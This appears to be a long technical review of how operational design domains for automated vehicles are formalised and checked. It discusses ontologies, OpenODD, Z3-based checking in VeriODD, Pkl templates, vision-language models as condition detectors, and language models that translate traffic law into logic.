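Separate lists of junctions and speed limits can't express this. If both lists are complete, they allow all four cells. Removing "priority junction" or "above 40 mph" from its list excludes a whole row or column, and with it a cell that the vehicle could handle. Shakeri's notation can express the restriction directly:

¬(junction = priority ∧ speed limit > 40 mph)

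Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but this one can be written with just "not" and "and". The shuttle's speed limit in rain can be written the same way, as ¬(rain > 0 ∧ speed > 10 mph).

Searching for test scenarios is harder because a scenario can include several junctions. In Catapult's catalogue, each scenario has a set of labels. Suppose a vehicle can't turn right at roundabouts, so the search excludes every scenario labelled both "right turn" and "roundabout". It will also exclude a scenario in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and then left at a roundabout. The vehicle should be able to handle that scenario, so the developers could miss an important test.

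The labels don't record which manoeuvre belongs to which junction. An ontology can, because it represents each junction as a separate individual. This class contains only scenarios in which the same junction meets both conditions of the earlier example:

Scenario ⊓ ∃includes.(PriorityJunction ⊓ ∃speedLimit.(> 40 mph))

Catapult considers splitting scenarios into simple scenes with at most one junction each, which would make labels work again in most cases. It also suggests describing scenarios and road networks in a language that programs can search directly, but says existing languages were not designed for this.

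### What an unlisted condition means

In one of BSI's examples, the ODD allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads and excludes minor roads, but lists neither slip roads nor shared spaces. If everything unlisted is outside the ODD, the vehicle may drive on motorways but not on the slip roads that lead to them. If everything unlisted is inside, it may also drive through shared spaces full of pedestrians.

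Catapult calls the first kind of definition "restrictive" and the second "permissive". They treat unlisted conditions differently:

| Condition | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the ODD | Inside | Outside |
| In the vocabulary but not listed in the ODD | Outside | Inside |
| Not in the vocabulary | Outside | Undefined |

A delivery robot in the station square could be an example of the last row. Under a restrictive definition, the shuttle leaves its ODD when it meets one. This is safer in theory, but it helps only if the shuttle can detect that something is unlisted.

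Real definitions are often partly permissive and partly restrictive, as in "rural roads except motorways". The terms are easy to confuse, and Catapult swaps them in its paragraph on mixed definitions, calling "not dirt roads" restrictive and "Motorways only" permissive.

Shakeri's formulas are permissive, so a specification that doesn't mention road types allows all of them. Shakeri points out that an ODD may omit smoke either because the sensors work in smoke or because the vehicle can't detect it. The formula allows driving in smoke in either case, but only working sensors are a good reason to allow it.

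The choice also matters when the vocabulary changes. Air temperature is only an optional extra in PAS 1883 but has its own clause in ISO 34503. Suppose a developer wrote an ODD in 2020 without mentioning temperature, and a program now reads it with the newer vocabulary. A strictly restrictive reading would allow no temperature, so the vehicle could never drive, whereas a permissive reading would allow −30 °C even if nobody had designed the vehicle for it.

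Both errors produce a valid file with the wrong meaning. Catapult warns that wrongly including a condition is dangerous when the ODD determines where a vehicle may drive, and wrongly excluding one is dangerous when the ODD determines which tests the vehicle must pass. It proposes tying every ODD to one version of the vocabulary, having every program check that version, and providing a migration tool that shows users any changes in meaning. It also suggests adding an "other" item at each level, so ODD authors can explicitly allow or exclude conditions that have no term yet.

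### ASAM OpenODD

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 are documents for people to read. ASAM, an association of car manufacturers, suppliers, software companies and research institutes, developed a machine-readable counterpart called OpenODD and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). According to ASAM, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, the technical author of PAS 1883, proposed the project.

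OpenODD provides a way to write an ODD with an existing taxonomy, such as that of ISO 34503. Shakeri notes in the talk that it was not meant to add another. Its core is a data model in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation for diagrams that show the kinds of record a program stores, their fields and how they are linked. The model contains taxonomies and modular rules that include or exclude particular conditions. It also covers the operational domain, the target operational domain and the COD, so engineers can describe a town's streets and a shuttle's limits in the same way.

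Because the model doesn't depend on any one file format, the same ODD can exist in several. ASAM names YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), tables such as spreadsheets, and the scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL, and intends ODDs to be translatable between them. In simplified form, without the standard's exact keywords, a rule that allows no more than moderate rain could look like this:

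| Form | The same rule |
|---|---|
| YAML | `include: {rain: [none, light, moderate]}` |
| Table row | include, rain, "none; light; moderate" |
| Scenario language | `keep(weather.rain in [none, light, moderate])` |

A town official could check the table, while a test engineer could use the third form alongside the scenarios themselves.

In the concept paper that preceded the standard, ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can ever be complete. An ODD can still be complete relative to a taxonomy if it determines which values of every attribute in the taxonomy are inside the ODD and which are outside. The permissive and restrictive modes help because they cover everything the author didn't mention. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, authors can set the mode for the whole ODD or for a single attribute. In the temperature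 example, they could make temperature permissive in an otherwise restrictive ODD if they had evidence that the vehicle works at any temperature it could be used in.

Each attribute still needs careful thought, whichever mode is used. ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD that doesn't mention lane width and so allows a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for a normal car.

The concept paper also lets authors define their own terms. One example defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with drops larger than 1 mm, a third threshold alongside those of BSI and A.U.T.O. Two OpenODD files can therefore both exclude "heavy rain" and mean different things, so anyone comparing them also has to compare the definitions they refer to.

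### Three vocabularies in OWL

ASAM has also published an ontology, OpenXOntology, as an OWL file. ASAM wants it to provide common definitions for its simulation standards, including OpenODD, OpenSCENARIO, OpenDRIVE and OpenLABEL (for labelling sensor data). Terms such as "lane" and "pedestrian" would then mean the same thing in maps, labels and test scenarios.

According to ASAM, the ontology covers roads and lanes, signs and signals, temporary changes such as diversions, road users, the environment, and radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings. The layer models cover similar content. A core module defines general concepts such as physical objects, a domain module defines road traffic concepts, and application modules add what a particular use requires, so far mainly for ODDs and scenarios. The definition of an ODD can therefore change without affecting the definition of a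 lane.

ASAM still classes OpenXOntology as a concept and asks its members for improvements. For OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0, ASAM promised only that "future revisions" would match the standard's terms with the ontology. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* describes OpenODD as based on OpenXOntology, but it cites the 2021 OpenODD concept. In its summary of the released OpenODD standard, ASAM names the UML data model as the basis.

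RWTH Aachen University's *SUNRISE Ontology* comes from an EU-funded project on safety assessment. It follows the taxonomies of ISO 34503 and the related scenario standard ISO 34504, and covers scenery, environmental conditions, and moving objects with their attributes. It also represents exposure (how often a condition occurs), which is needed to estimate risk in a safety case. Anyone can download and adapt version 1.0 under an open licence.

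A third vocabulary is an OWL version of ISO 14812, which defines terms for intelligent transport systems. Its entry *operational design domain* repeats the familiar definition in words, but has only one formal constraint. Read as a necessary condition, it says:

OperationalDesignDomain ⊑ ∃forAGiven.DrivingAutomationSystem

A reasoner told that x is an ODD can infer little more than that x is for some driving automation system. The axiom does not mention roads, weather or limits, so the reasoner could not determine whether the shuttle may drive in the rain. The SUNRISE ontology has many more of the concepts needed for this. The ISO 14812 entry is still useful as a stable reference for the term, but it shows that writing a vocabulary in OWL does not by itself make its definitions formal.

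### A data model instead of description logic

A data model is better at detecting missing entries. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) puts the ISO 34503 taxonomy into Pkl, Apple's configuration language. In its template, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7, while the direction of travel (left-hand or right-hand traffic) has no default. If a user enters a width of 4 metres or omits the direction of travel, the program reports an error.

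In OWL, by contrast, a missing direction of travel would not cause an error, even if an axiom stated that every ODD has one. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner would infer that the ODD has a direction that nobody has stated yet. This is sensible when a camera can see only part of a street, but not when a manufacturer is supposed to fill in a form completely.

The same difference affects the search for test scenarios that contain no fast priority junction. A simulated scenario contains only what its file describes, so a database search can usually treat unlisted junctions as absent, whereas an OWL reasoner would need an explicit statement that the list of junctions is complete.

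A data model is also easier to use for people who don't know formal logic, and engineers can still run logical checks by passing the rules in an OpenODD-style file to a solver. Skoglund and colleagues, who worked in the EU project that produced the SUNRISE ontology, convert their files into tree diagrams for reviewers.

But checking a value's type and range doesn't establish what the value means. One of Skoglund and colleagues' example files gives a lane dimension of 2.8, which passes the check but could mean either that the vehicle needs lanes at least 2.8 metres wide or that it can use only lanes of exactly that width.

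Description logic is more useful for comparing definitions. An engineer could write the two thresholds for heavy rain like this, with rates in mm per hour:

HeavyRainBSI ≡ Rain ⊓ ∃rate.[7.6, 50)

HeavyRainAUTO ≡ Rain ⊓ ∃rate.[10, 50)

The reasoner could then prove that all heavy rain in A.U.T.O.'s sense is also heavy in BSI's sense, but not the reverse. A vehicle with evidence for all rain below A.U.T.O.'s threshold would therefore also have evidence for all rain below BSI's. In a data model, "heavy" is only a value in a list, and a program cannot compare two such values unless someone has written a conversion.

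The two can be used together, with an ontology for the definitions and a data file for each vehicle's limits. As with "mounted" in the two definitions of a cyclist, the proof about rain holds only if both definitions use "rate" in the same way, for instance as a one-minute average.

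## Checking an operational design domain with a solver

*VeriODD*, from Clausthal University of Technology, presents a tool that uses a solver to check whether the limits in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) contradict each other and whether the vehicle is within them at a given moment. The tool reads an ODD and a current operational domain (COD), both written in YAML, and translates them into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for this kind of solver. Microsoft's Z3 solver then checks the formulas. Engineers previously had to translate such files by hand, which was slow and led to errors.

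Users can't change the tool's logical keywords, such as INCLUDE_AND, but they can replace the list of conditions. The developers plan to align the format fully with OpenODD's.

### Satisfiable and valid formulas

A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values for its variables makes it true, and valid if every choice does. For example, "length > 12" is satisfiable because a length of 13 makes it true, but it isn't valid because a length of 10 makes it false. "Length > 12 and length < 10" is unsatisfiable. Z3 returns SAT or UNSAT, and for SAT it can also give values that make the formula true.

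Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, part of the guide to Z3, explains that a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Z3 has no separate test for validity, so an engineer proves that something is always true by using the solver to show that no case makes it false.

### A parking space in the snow

The main example in *VeriODD* is a parking assistant. Its ODD has three modules, which look like this in shortened form:

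supported = (length > 12 m) ∧ curve

unsupported = (surface = puddle ∨ surface = snow) ∧ (location = shoulder ∨ location = partly in own lane)

ODD = supported ∧ ¬unsupported

The COD describes a parking space that is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. The length and the curve make "supported" true. But the snow and the shoulder together make "unsupported" true as well, so the ODD formula is false. Z3 returns UNSAT, which means the space is outside the ODD.

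If the same space is in a marked bay away from the shoulder, Z3 returns SAT and the assistant may park in the snow, because the exclusion applies only when both the surface and the location are unsuitable. The author may have wanted this, perhaps because snow hides the edge of the shoulder, or may have meant to exclude snow everywhere. Three surfaces (dry, puddle, snow) and three locations (bay, shoulder, partly in the vehicle's own lane) give nine combinations, and the formula excludes four. Joining the two lists with "or" would exclude eight and leave only a dry bay.

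Both versions are consistent, so the solver can't determine which one the author meant. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes this limit for verifiers in general. The tool can also write the formulas in a simpler notation for people to review. Besides the "and", a reviewer might notice that the ODD requires a curve, which excludes every straight parking space.

### When the location is missing

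Suppose the COD gives the length, the curve and the snow but no location. Z3 can then assign any value to the location, and it returns SAT because a marked bay would satisfy the formula. This result shows only that *some* location would be inside the ODD, so if the assistant treated it as permission, it could park on a snowy shoulder.

To prove that the space is inside the ODD at every possible location, an engineer has to test the COD together with the negated ODD. If Z3 returned UNSAT, no location would violate the ODD. Here it returns SAT again, for example with the shoulder as the location, so the proof fails.

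The two tests together distinguish four cases:

| COD (13 metres and on a curve, except in the last row) | With the ODD | With the negated ODD | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, marked bay | SAT | UNSAT | Inside the ODD |
| Snow, shoulder | UNSAT | SAT | Outside the ODD |
| Snow, no location | SAT | SAT | Undetermined |
| Dry, no location | SAT | UNSAT | Inside the ODD, whatever the location |
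| One sensor reports 13 metres, another 11 | UNSAT | UNSAT | The COD contradicts itself |

In the last row, the first test alone would suggest that the space is outside the ODD, although the real problem is a conflict between two sensors.

*VeriODD* does not describe a check of the negated ODD. In this example, users can get the same result by selecting the "unsupported" module and testing it with the COD, but only because the length and the curve are known to satisfy the "supported" module. If the length were missing too, users would need the full negation.

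An OWL reasoner would leave the snowy space without a location undetermined from the start, because of the open-world assumption.

Negating an ODD can also help compare it with a plan. If the hospital shuttle's timetable were based on a speed of 15 mph in all weather, a solver could search for a situation that fits the timetable but not the ODD. It might return light rain and a speed of 12 mph, which exceeds the shuttle's limit in rain.

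### What the consistency check misses

Without a COD, the solver checks whether any situation can satisfy the ODD. The check fails if, for example, one module requires a space of more than 12 metres and another requires a space of less than 10. An ODD that allowed only spaces of exactly 13 metres would still pass, because one permitted situation is enough.

A less obvious problem is that the published formulas treat the surface and the location as free text, so Z3 can assign them values that don't exist in the taxonomy. For example, if the taxonomy contains only dry, wet and snow-covered surfaces and an author excludes all three, the vehicle can never park. Z3 would still return SAT, because an empty string, for instance, is none of the three. To prevent this, the formula would have to restrict the surface to those three values.

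The published formulas use a whole number for the length. A space of 12.5 metres is long enough, but the assistant will reject it if other software rounds the length down to 12 before the check.

### Tests and running times

*VeriODD* includes 145 "golden" unit tests, which compare the tool's output with stored results. The tests cover all four translations, from ODD and COD files into both SMT-LIB and the simpler notation. They can detect an unintended change in a translation. But if the developers misunderstood a keyword, the stored result may contain the same mistake.

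To measure the running time, they checked between 10 and 5,000 CODs against two ODDs, one with six variables and one with 1,000. The smaller one is the parking example, which actually has four variables and six conditions on them. The time grew approximately linearly with the number of CODs, as one would expect, because the tool started a new solver for each COD. At ten checks per second, 5,000 CODs correspond to a little over eight minutes of driving.

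Two sizes of ODD are too few to show how the running time depends on size. Checking a complete COD is also easy, since the solver only inserts the values and evaluates the formula. It has to search when values are missing or when it checks an ODD for consistency. The published timings are for CODs, so they don't show how long a consistency check of a large ODD would take.

The tool also worked as intended on material from a car manufacturer, but a confidentiality agreement prevents the developers from sharing that material, so others can't repeat this test.

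### Catching entry errors with Pkl

Many mistakes in an ODD are simple entry errors, which a typed configuration language can catch before a solver runs. The Pkl template by Skoglund and colleagues catches missing entries and values outside their range. When they entered a speed limit of 31 where the template allowed at most 30, the error message gave the value, the rule it violated and the line containing the rule. Users can change existing fields but can't add new ones, so Pkl also rejects a misspelt field name.

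Pkl and a solver detect different mistakes:

| Mistake | Pkl template | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| A number outside its permitted range | Detected | Not detected unless the formula includes the range |
| A misspelt value from a fixed list | Detected | Treated as a different value if the variable is free text |
| A required entry left out | Detected | The solver chooses a value |
| Two rules that can't both be satisfied | Detected only if someone has written a check for it | Detected |
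| "And" written instead of "or" | Not detected | Not detected, unless it makes the ODD unsatisfiable |

A misspelt value can be dangerous in a COD. If the file for the snowy space contained "on_sholder" and the tool's parser accepted it, the location would match neither excluded value and Z3 would return SAT.

The template can also reject correct entries. Its maximum lane width is 3.2 metres, but lanes on German motorways are usually 3.5 or 3.75 metres wide. Someone would have to change the template before a manufacturer could use it to describe a motorway with lanes that wide.

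Skoglund and colleagues set eight criteria for their approach and judged five met and three partly met. The template doesn't refer directly to the taxonomy in ISO 34503, so people have to make sure that each field keeps its meaning. Pkl has no built-in version management, so other tools have to provide it. They left further work on runtime use, such as ways to compare ODDs, for later. A solver can compare ODDs, and Pkl can produce YAML files, so a team could check its entries in Pkl and then convert the result into the form that VeriODD reads.

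### Errors in the perceived conditions

If a camera mistakes packed snow for dry asphalt, the COD will be wrong. The solver will then correctly prove that the situation described by the COD is inside the ODD, but the vehicle will be in a different situation.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems in a safety argument for automated lorries that drive between logistics hubs. The ODD in its example excludes heavy snowfall. One claim in the argument is that the lorry correctly determines conditions such as the road type and snowfall. A solver can't support that claim, but it can support another, that the lorry correctly compares these conditions with the permitted ones.

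For the first claim, Loba and colleagues suggest monitoring how often the lorries fail to detect snowfall. A lorry that misses heavy snow will not start a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping safely. If this happens too often, the manufacturer may have to restrict the ODD or change the sensors.

A vehicle can be outside its ODD and still appear to drive normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that can still drive but could no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The danger becomes apparent only when something fails. Near a boundary, a vehicle may also cross in and out of its ODD many times without detecting it. Rain that varied between 7.5 and 7.7 mm per hour would be enough to cause this for the shuttle.

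### Vision-language models as sensors

A full ODD taxonomy contains so many conditions that training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could recognise the conditions without special training. If so, engineers could add a condition by describing it in words.

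They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 conditions. The conditions are 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. They left out pedestrians and vehicles, for which good detectors already exist. Most images show daytime scenes.

Each image has a label for only its most prominent condition, so the test measures recall, the proportion of images for which the model reports the labelled condition. It can't measure how often a model reports conditions that aren't there, so a model that listed all 232 conditions for every image would have perfect recall.

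They first compared nine ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and the counts exclude the image itself:

| Prompt | Tokens per image | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the road type, then look only for conditions that fit it | 372 | 0.22 |
| Check the first answer again | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| One list of all conditions (baseline) | 1,371 | 0.40 |
| Five specialised prompts, with descriptions retrieved from a database | 1,512 | 0.53 |
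| Five specialised prompts | 2,117 | 0.59 |
| One long prompt that goes through five stages | 23,600 | 0.59 |
| Five specialised prompts with clearer names for the conditions | 12,258 | 0.65 |
| Five specialised prompts, each using the earlier answers | 25,980 | 0.68 |
| Five specialised prompts with step-by-step instructions | 24,460 | 0.73 |

The specialised prompts divide the conditions among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather. The best version used about 18 times as many text tokens as the baseline. Prompts that made later answers depend on earlier ones often did worse, because early mistakes carried over. If the model mistakes a motorway for a city street, it will not check for conditions that occur only on motorways.

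Ünal and colleagues then gave the best prompt to four models. They also adapted it for Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street images with more complete labels, which allowed them to measure precision, the proportion of a model's reports that are correct:

| Model | Recall, all 232 conditions | Recall, weather | Precision, Mapillary | Recall, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
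| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The models did better on Mapillary because it has fewer and broader categories, such as roads and buildings, which are common in training data. The differences in weather recognition are less certain than they look because only 120 images show weather. Llama's lead over GPT-4o is about six images. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show what newer models can do.

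Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to monitor the ODD on its own in a moving vehicle. They see a use for the model offline, such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct its errors.

They also warn that a false report can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, which is itself dangerous in dense traffic. This applies to conditions that the ODD excludes, such as snow. For conditions that the ODD requires, such as visible lane markings, the effects are reversed:

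| Error | Excluded condition (snow) | Required condition (lane markings) |
|---|---|---|
| Present but not reported | The vehicle continues outside its ODD | The vehicle stops unnecessarily |
| Reported but not present | The vehicle stops unnecessarily | The vehicle continues outside its ODD |

A single recall figure doesn't show how safe a model would be as an ODD sensor. For lane markings, precision matters more for safety than recall.

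Recognition errors are also more likely to affect the result when an ODD rule requires several conditions to hold together. In the parking example, the assistant has to recognise both the snow and the shoulder to reject the space. If it recognised each 73% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would recognise both only 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, the basic check would return SAT and the assistant would park.

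Testing the negated ODD as well would prevent some of these errors, provided that the perception software reports its uncertainty. The weather prompt by Ünal and colleagues lets the model give two labels when it is uncertain. If a similar prompt for road surfaces returned "snow or wet asphalt", the COD could join the two labels with "or". For a space on the shoulder, both tests would then return SAT, and the assistant could treat the result as undetermined and look for another space. If the model confidently reported dry asphalt instead, both tests would indicate that the space was inside the ODD.

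## What limits scale, and what a safety case can rest on

The parking assistant's ODD has four variables. Cities, traffic codes and vehicle fleets involve far more, and developers have tested formal models on only a small share of them. The table compares five of the systems described so far.

| | RONNY | Motorway scene generator | A.U.T.O. | Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis | VeriODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
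| Formalism | Description logic | Ontology with if-then rules | OWL 2 with rules, later temporal queries | OWL with SWRL rules | Formulas for the Z3 solver |
| Size | About 50 classes, 30 relations | 284 classes, 762 axioms, 75 rules | 676 classes, 213 relations, 1,449 axioms | Four published rules | ODDs with 4 and 1,000 variables |
| Tested on | 23 real intersections | 30 generated scenarios in a simulator | 16 drone recordings, then simulated traffic | Two scenarios entered by hand | Up to 5,000 CODs |
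| Consistency check | Yes, two contradictions | 700 scenarios against the ontology | Intended for observed traffic, not tested | Yes, passed before and after the repair | Yes, without published running times |
| Traceable to | General reflection on roads | Road design guidelines, expert knowledge | A catalogue of risk factors | § 26 StVO and recorded assumptions | The ODD file |
| Largest scale measured | Ten intersections, about an hour for a medium one | 12,475 generated scenarios | 20 seconds of traffic, two hours for one hard query | Two scenarios | 5,000 complete CODs |
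| No published measurement of | Reasoning with traffic law | How an automated vehicle copes with the scenes | Agreement with human judgement | Effort or speed at a larger scale | Time to check a large ODD for consistency |

RONNY's consistency check was the most informative because Hummel compared the axioms with real intersections, which exposed a faulty axiom about cycle lanes. A check on definitions alone, or on scenes invented to fit them, is less likely to find such a mistake.

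The number of classes in an ontology is a poor guide to how fast a reasoner will run. RONNY's reasoner failed on most intersections with an ontology of about 50 classes, while reasoners can sort a medical vocabulary of more than 300,000 classes within minutes. Speed depends a lot on which logical constructs the axioms use and how many facts they apply to.

### Worst-case reasoning time

The time needed to check an OWL 2 ontology can grow doubly exponentially with its size (complexity class N2ExpTime). In the worst case, an ontology of size n takes roughly 2^(2ⁿ) steps. At a billion steps per second, that is about four seconds for n = 5 and 585 years for n = 6.

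This result applies to the hardest possible OWL 2 ontologies, so it doesn't predict how long a particular traffic ontology will take. With the same version of A.U.T.O. and the same simulated crossroads, for example, one query took 1.5 seconds and another took two hours. But the result rules out a reasoner that is fast on every ontology. A team therefore has to measure the running time again whenever it adds an axiom, and a vehicle that reasons while driving needs a safe response if the reasoner doesn't finish in time.

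Adding SWRL rules without restrictions makes reasoning undecidable, so no program can be guaranteed to reach an answer in every case. Reasoners such as Pellet, which Westhofen and colleagues used, avoid this by applying rules only to individuals named in the A-Box. A rule can therefore fail to apply to something the reasoner has inferred to exist. For example, if an axiom states that every valid pedestrian crossing has white stripes, and the A-Box lists a valid crossing but no stripes, the reasoner can infer that there are stripes. But a rule that starts "if the crossing has stripes s" will not apply, because the A-Box has no named individual for those stripes.

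### What the faster versions of OWL leave out

The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains OWL, also defines three restricted versions, called profiles. OWL 2 EL is for ontologies with very many definitions, OWL 2 QL for large databases, and OWL 2 RL for reasoning with if-then rules. In EL and RL, reasoning takes polynomial time, so doubling the size of the input multiplies the worst-case time by a roughly constant factor, such as eight. In QL, a program can turn a question into an ordinary database query.

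To get this speed, authors give up some kinds of statement:

| Statement | Full OWL 2 | EL | QL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human who rides a bicycle is a bicyclist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every bicyclist rides some bicycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every lane is for turning left, turning right or driving straight on | Yes | No | No | No |
| A crossing with no priority sign or light on any arm is unregulated | Yes | No | No | No |
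| Rain of 7.6 to 50 mm per hour is heavy | Yes | No | No | No |

The last three statements matter most on the road. If a car used one of the profiles, other software would have to decide whether rain is heavy and determine that a crossing is unregulated before the reasoner could apply the rule about traffic from the right. The reasoner would be fast, but it could no longer compare two definitions of heavy rain or prove that a list of scenario types is complete.

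Some traffic knowledge can't be expressed even in full OWL 2, so a faster OWL reasoner wouldn't help with it. Suppose a car stops braking at the moment a pedestrian starts to cross, and the pedestrian crosses entirely within a red phase. The braking must then have begun before the red phase, at the same moment as it, or during it. Westhofen and colleagues point out that OWL 2 can't express this kind of rule because the rule's conclusion contains an "or" between relations.

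### Modelling by hand

Someone also has to write the definitions and enter the facts. A.U.T.O. covers 16 of roughly 300 catalogued risk factors. If each of the others took three working days (a figure assumed for illustration), one person would need about four years to add them. That person would have to understand traffic law, logic and what sensors can measure.

Reuse can save some of this work, and Luettin and colleagues call it one of the main benefits of ontologies. Westhofen and colleagues reused existing ontologies for time and geometry in A.U.T.O., but they left out the top level because they found no general-purpose ontology that met their needs. They could convert their recordings easily because the team had developed the data format alongside A.U.T.O., so a manufacturer with its own format would have more work to do.

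Unmaintained reasoners are a particular problem for a safety case, because cars can stay on the road for 15 years or more and a manufacturer may have to repeat a check after an accident. Westhofen and colleagues also mention an apparently abandoned prototype for spatial reasoning. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by archiving the software with its results. It can also run the same OWL file through two reasoners and compare the answers.

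In the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, engineers enter each scenario by hand. Salem and colleagues describe a trade-off between traceability and general rules. An assumption about one pedestrian beside one crossing is easy to check, but it may not hold elsewhere. A rule for the whole ODD takes less work per scenario, but it is harder to tell which condition caused a failure. Salem and colleagues leave open how far findings from single scenarios apply to a whole operational domain.

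### Keeping up with the law

A rule base that is correct today can become wrong without anyone editing it. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that legal duties can differ even between cities and that amendments take effect on specific dates, so they consider hand-written rule bases costly to maintain.

Suppose a new overtaking rule takes effect on 1 January. In December, a manufacturer needs both versions, because its engineers are testing against the new rule while its vehicles still have to follow the old one. If an ontology contained both rules without dates, a vehicle could have two conflicting duties. Attaching dates and places to each rule lets the software select the right one and lets an investigator later reconstruct what the law required at the time of a crash.

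Changing a shared term is harder to manage than changing a single rule. Many of the motorway rules that Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues formalised share terms. If lawmakers decided that electric scooters count as vehicles, every rule about vehicles could change its effect even though its text stayed the same. An ontology helps because a program can list every rule that depends on the term, but someone still has to review each one and repeat the affected tests.

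### Vague limits and uncertain readings

Westhofen and colleagues assume sharp definitions and perfect data, and they say later work must drop both assumptions. Vague definitions and imperfect data need different solutions. Suppose a gauge reads 9 mm of rain per hour. A more accurate gauge would help if the real value could be anywhere between 6 and 12, but not if it's unclear whether 9 mm per hour counts as heavy rain.

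Fuzzy logic handles vague terms by allowing degrees of truth, so that rain of 9 mm per hour might be "heavy" to degree 0.6. But the vehicle must still either continue or stop, so its developers have to set a sharp limit on the degree of truth instead of on the rainfall.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, handle uncertain conditions by combining an ontology with a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of one condition depends on others. Their example is a self-parking car. They use a hazard analysis to find conditions, such as fog or poor light, that could make its object detector miss a pedestrian, and describe these conditions in a description logic aligned with OpenODD. While the car is driving, the network uses current readings to estimate how likely the detector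 is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. If the fog reading is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, unless the network also models that sensor's errors.

They also let a program learn ODD limits from simulation runs, but some of the published limits contradict each other. For certain light and visibility values, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. Under those conditions, a car at 60 km/h on a dry day would be both inside and outside the ODD. Another pair of rules allows fast driving in very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but forbids it when visibility is better. A solver could find the contradiction about speed, but a person would have to notice that the visibility rules make no sense, because they are logically consistent.

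### Language models that translate the law

Language models could reduce the work of writing rules. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), GPT-4 translated 72.91% of traffic rules correctly into metric temporal logic in the TR2MTL study of 2024.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. The model had to translate them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They compared three methods:

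| Input and prompt | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Rule in controlled English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |
| Rule in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
| Rule in ordinary English, with four-stage instructions and no examples | 15 of 20 |

In the four-stage version, the model identifies who is doing what under which conditions, describes the traffic scene, including anything the rule leaves unsaid, writes the code, and then presents the result with an explanation. Zin and colleagues found that this version captured implied causes, exceptions and the difference between duties and permissions more reliably. The sample is small, however, and with 15 of 20 answers correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

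One of their example translations shows why a person has to check the code. The original rule forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line. In shortened form, the translation is:

prohibited(overtake(Driver, Vehicle)) if the line is solid and the driver overtakes by using the oncoming lane

The conclusion refers to overtaking but not to the oncoming lane. Suppose a planner considers two ways to pass a cyclist, one using the oncoming lane and one staying within the vehicle's own wide lane. Once the first plan is in the program's list of facts, the program infers that overtaking this cyclist is prohibited, which also rules out the second plan.

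Vocabulary is another source of errors. Zin and colleagues gave the model 60 predefined terms but allowed it to add others, and they have not yet developed a way to review the additions. If a translated rule used "travelling_on" where the scene data used "driving_on", the rule would never apply. Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false, so a query about whether a manoeuvre was prohibited would return "no".

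Jian and colleagues studied an earlier step, finding out which situations a law applies to. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, match each to a taxonomy of 227 scenario labels:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 0.956 | 0.193 |
| Conventional fine-tuning | 0.390 | 0.873 |
| Retrieval of passages from a standard | 0.925 | 0.397 |
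| A trained prompt for each label | 0.953 | 0.763 |

Without extra training, the model gave about four wrong labels for every correct one. It often relied on what usually occurs together in traffic. For example, it tended to add "intersection" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but not intersections. After conventional fine-tuning, it gave so few labels that it missed most of the correct ones. With a trained prompt for each label, it found almost as many correct labels as it had without extra training, but about a quarter of its answers were still wrong.

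They then had the model derive driving requirements and scored its output by similarity to human-written reference texts. Such scores can overlook a serious error, because "Do not park within 30 metres of the junction" and "Do not park within 50 metres of the junction" differ in only one word.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and Qwen3-8B is a small model, so these results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But even if a much better model translated 95% of the 111 motorway rules correctly, five or six would be wrong, and a lawyer would have to read all 111 to find them.

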